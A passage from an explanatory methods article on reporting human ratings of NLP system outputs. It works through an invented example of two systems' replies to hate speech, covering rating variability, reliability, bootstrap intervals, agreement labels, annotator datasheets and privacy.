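| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 4, 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 3, 5, 3, 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.5 | 0.33 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A typical paper might report the results like this, adding that the workers reached "moderate agreement" and that the judge's correlation with them, corrected for noise, was 0.70:

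| System | Opposition |
|---|---|
| X | 3.15 ± 1.15 |
| Y | 4.05 ± 0.76 |

The workers disagreed equally about both systems. The ± figures are between-item SDs, which describe how much the replies differed from one another, but many readers would take them to mean that the workers disagreed more about system X.

A better report has one table for the systems and one for the criterion. All intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

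| System | Mean opposition (interval) | Replies, N | Ratings per reply, K | Within-item SD | Between-item SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.15 (2.63 to 3.67) | 50 | 4 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| Y | 4.05 (3.57 to 4.53) | 50 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Y minus X | 0.90 (0.46 to 1.34) | | | | |

| Opposition, all 100 replies | Estimate (interval) |
|---|---|
| Reliability of one worker | 0.62 (0.53 to 0.70) |
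| Reliability of the four-worker mean | 0.87 (0.82 to 0.91) |
| Ceiling | 0.93 (0.91 to 0.95) |
| Judge's correlation with the four-worker mean | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.75) |
| Judge's share of the ceiling | 70% (56% to 81%) |

A study with several criteria needs the second table for each one. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), which tests automatic judges of synthetic speech, does part of this. For each quality its three linguists rated, it gives Krippendorff's alpha, the number of samples and a 95% interval from resampling.

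### The calculation behind each cell

The estimates for system X and for the criterion come from these sums:

| Cell | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Mean, X | (10 × 1.5 + 10 × 2.5 + 10 × 3 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 4.5 + 5 × 5) / 50 = 3.15 |
| Within-item SD, X | √[(10 × 0.33 + 10 × 1.67 + 10 × 0.67 + 10 × 1.33 + 5 × 0.33) / 50] = √0.83 = 0.91 |
| Between-item SD, X | √[(10 × 1.65² + 10 × 0.65² + 10 × 0.15² + 10 × 0.85² + 5 × 1.35² + 5 × 1.85²) / 49] = √1.33 = 1.15 |
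| Reliability of the four-worker mean | 1 − 0.61/4.61 = 0.87 |
| Reliability of one worker | (4.61 − 0.61) / (4.61 + 3 × 0.61) = 0.62 |
| Ceiling | √0.87 = 0.93 |
| Judge's correlation | 60 / √(75 × 114) = 0.65 |
| Share of the ceiling | 0.65/0.93 = 70% |

System Y's cells use the same formulas. Its mean is 202.5/50, its within-item variance is also 0.83, and its between-item variance is 28.6/49.

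In the reliability formulas, 4.61 is K times the variance of the 100 panel means (4 × 1.152), and 0.61 is the error variance of a single rating after removing differences in strictness between workers. These differences don't affect the correlation because every worker rated every reply. The workers' overall averages were 2.95, 3.65, 3.70 and 4.10, which have a variance of 0.228, so the error variance is (0.833 − 0.228) × 100/99 = 0.61. The reliability intervals use the F distribution with 99 and 297 degrees of freedom.

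In the judge's correlation, 60 is the sum of the products of paired deviations, and 75 and 114 are the sums of squared deviations for the judge and the panel. The interval for the share treats the ceiling as exact to keep the example simple. In a real study, researchers should resample the two together.

The intervals for the means should cover both the choice of replies and the choice of workers:

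1. Draw 50 replies per system, with replacement.
2. Draw four workers, with replacement, and use the same four for both systems.
3. Average the drawn workers' ratings of the drawn replies.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the middle 95% of the results.

When workers have rated different texts, each rating's weight is the number of times its text was drawn multiplied by the number of times its worker was drawn.

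When every worker rates every reply, a formula gives the variance from this resampling. For system X, the workers' averages were 2.50, 3.10, 3.40 and 3.60. Their squared distances from the overall mean of 3.15 add up to 0.69, and dividing by 4² gives 0.043. The squared distances of the replies' means add up to 65.1, and dividing by 50² gives 0.026. Workers' reactions to particular replies add another 0.002. The total is 0.071, so the standard error is 0.27 and the interval is 3.15 ± 0.52, or 2.63 to 3.67. Resampling only the replies would give 2.83 to 3.47, which is too narrow for a claim about workers in general.

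The intervals for X and Y overlap, but the interval for their difference is clearly above zero. A worker who is strict with one system is usually strict with the other, so most of that strictness cancels out in the difference. The difference row is therefore the one to use for comparing systems.

### Labels, histograms and words for agreement

The safest option is to replace ± with words, as in "mean 4.05, within-item SD 0.91", which readers can't mistake for a standard error. If the ± has to stay, the caption should name both the statistic and the source of variation, for example "SD of the 50 replies' mean ratings".

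A table needs a histogram beside it when the mean is a poor guide to the typical rating. System Y's mean was 4.05, but only 15% of its ratings were 4s, while half were 5s and 28% were 3s. A histogram of all the ratings would show this spread, but not whether it came from differences between replies or disagreement between workers. A second histogram, of the gap between each reply's highest and lowest ratings, would show that 25 of system Y's 50 replies had a gap of two points. On 20 of those 25, workers A and C gave a 3 while B and D gave a 5, which looks more like two views of opposition than random noise.

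Words such as "moderate" are no substitute for the numbers. Many authors grade agreement by labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which include "slight" (0 to 0.20), "fair" (to 0.40), "moderate" (to 0.60), "substantial" (to 0.80) and "almost perfect". The invented ratings could earn any of the top four:

| Measure | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, system Y's replies | 0.31 | Fair |
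| Alpha, system X's replies | 0.57 | Moderate |
| Alpha, all replies | 0.53 | Moderate |
| Reliability of one worker, strictness removed | 0.62 | Substantial |
| Reliability of the four-worker mean | 0.87 | Almost perfect |

Alpha is lower for system Y only because its replies differed less in quality. James notes that not all researchers accept these thresholds, and that psychology and medicine often expect an intraclass correlation (ICC) above 0.75. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether the labels should apply to averages. They recommend reporting both the reliability of single ratings, which describes the rating process, and the reliability of the averages, which describes the data people use.

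Because the choice of measure matters so much, *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) advises researchers to choose their main coefficient in advance and report at least one alternative. The paper is about labeling tasks, but the advice applies equally to ratings.

James's guide can help researchers choose an agreement coefficient. Cohen's kappa works for only two raters, and Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of ratings for every item. Krippendorff's alpha has neither restriction, and researchers can adapt its distance function to the rating scale. The ICC suits continuous scores. James also recommends reporting a measure of spread beside the coefficient.

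### Why the raw correlation has to stay

The raw correlation is what the study observed, while the corrected correlation is an estimate that depends on assumptions about the raters' errors. Very different evidence can produce the same corrected value. The invented judge's 0.70 comes from a raw correlation of 0.65 and a ceiling of 0.93. A raw correlation of 0.35 and a ceiling of 0.50 would also give 0.70, but with 100 texts its interval would run from 0.33 to just above 1, even if the ceiling were exact. A reader who sees only the two corrected values can't tell which result to trust.

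Researchers should also report the raw correlation within each system (here 0.69 for X and 0.53 for Y), because it depends on the choice of texts.

### Describing the raters and releasing their ratings

Readers also need to know who the raters were, how the researchers recruited and trained them, and which texts each one rated, since that affects whether differences in strictness matter. Readers can't calculate the ceiling without the number of ratings per text, which Jones and colleagues don't state for the replies to hate speech.

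Excluding ratings can change the scores, as it did when Karpinska and colleagues removed hurried workers' ratings. Authors should therefore state their exclusion rule, say whether they chose it before seeing the results, and give the main scores with and without the excluded ratings.

A data file with one row per rating lets readers check all of this. For one of system Y's disputed replies, it could look like this:

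| Item | System | Criterion | Rater | Rating | Position in rater's list | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Y | Opposition | r1 | 3 | 7 | No |
| 64 | Y | Opposition | r2 | 5 | 31 | No |
| 64 | Y | Opposition | r3 | 3 | 18 | No |
| 64 | Y | Opposition | r4 | 5 | 52 | No |

With a file of each annotator's ratings, anyone can recalculate the tables, try another coefficient or look for groups of raters who disagree. Flagging excluded ratings instead of deleting them lets readers test the exclusion rule. In 2021, Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz argued for releasing each annotator's labels, and Wong and Paritosh did so for WordSim.

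The Human Evaluation Datasheet is a standard form for recording the details of a study. Belz and Thomson's version 3.0 is online and has five sections, which cover the paper and its resources, the systems, the study design and evaluators, the rating criteria, and ethics. Researchers fill in the criteria section once for each criterion. In this version, they report separately how well evaluators agreed with one another and how consistent each was with their own earlier ratings, giving the method and score for both. They also report whether the evaluators were experts, were paid, knew the authors or were authors themselves.

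Researchers can complete most of the datasheet before they collect any ratings. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) makes this point about the original version. Belz and Thomson recommend doing so as part of preregistration, which means recording the plan publicly in advance. Afterward, researchers can export the form as an appendix or as a file that software can compare with those from other studies.

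### Privacy, space and small samples

Publishing individual ratings can expose the annotators, especially on subjects such as hate speech, where a rating may reveal a political view. Replacing platform account numbers with new random codes for each study removes the most obvious link to them, but personal details can still reveal who they are. As an example of thorough reporting, Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce part of a study that lists the ages, genders and ethnicities of its 14 annotators as separate totals. If a data file listed all three beside each annotator's code, someone who knew the team might be able to work out who gave which ratings.

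Researchers can avoid this by publishing personal details only as totals or broad groups, and by asking raters for consent before the study starts. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also warn against collecting sensitive details that a study doesn't need. If even coded ratings are too risky to publish, the mean, SD and number of ratings for each text are enough to make a basic estimate of the ceiling, but not to separate raters' strictness from other errors.

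Lack of space is a weaker objection, since Mei and colleagues needed only about 160 words for a sample description of their own annotation that covers the annotators, their training, the number of papers and the agreement. Their description also shows why the underlying numbers should be available. They report 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions there but 81% in the methods section, and they call kappas of 0.25 to 0.3 "moderate" when the usual label is "fair". The main text can give the mean, its interval and the within-item SD, with the rest in an appendix.

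Shimorina and Belz (2022) say that filling in a datasheet takes substantial effort, but Belz and Thomson say that the effort falls considerably with each use.

Three ratings are too few to measure disagreement on a single text, but the within-item SD combines all the texts, so even a small study can estimate it. With 50 texts and three ratings each, its typical error is only about 7% if the rating errors are independent and normally distributed. If each text has only one rating, the cell should say "cannot be estimated", because readers could take a blank or a zero to mean that nobody disagreed.

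Having few workers is harder to fix. Resampling four workers understates how much strictness varies in the wider population, so the interval for system X is too narrow. A formula that allows for the small number of workers widens it from 2.63–3.67 to about 2.45–3.85. The interval for the difference between the systems barely changes, at 0.47 to 1.33. Four workers can therefore provide good evidence that Y is better than X, but only a rough estimate of the score either system would get from workers in general.
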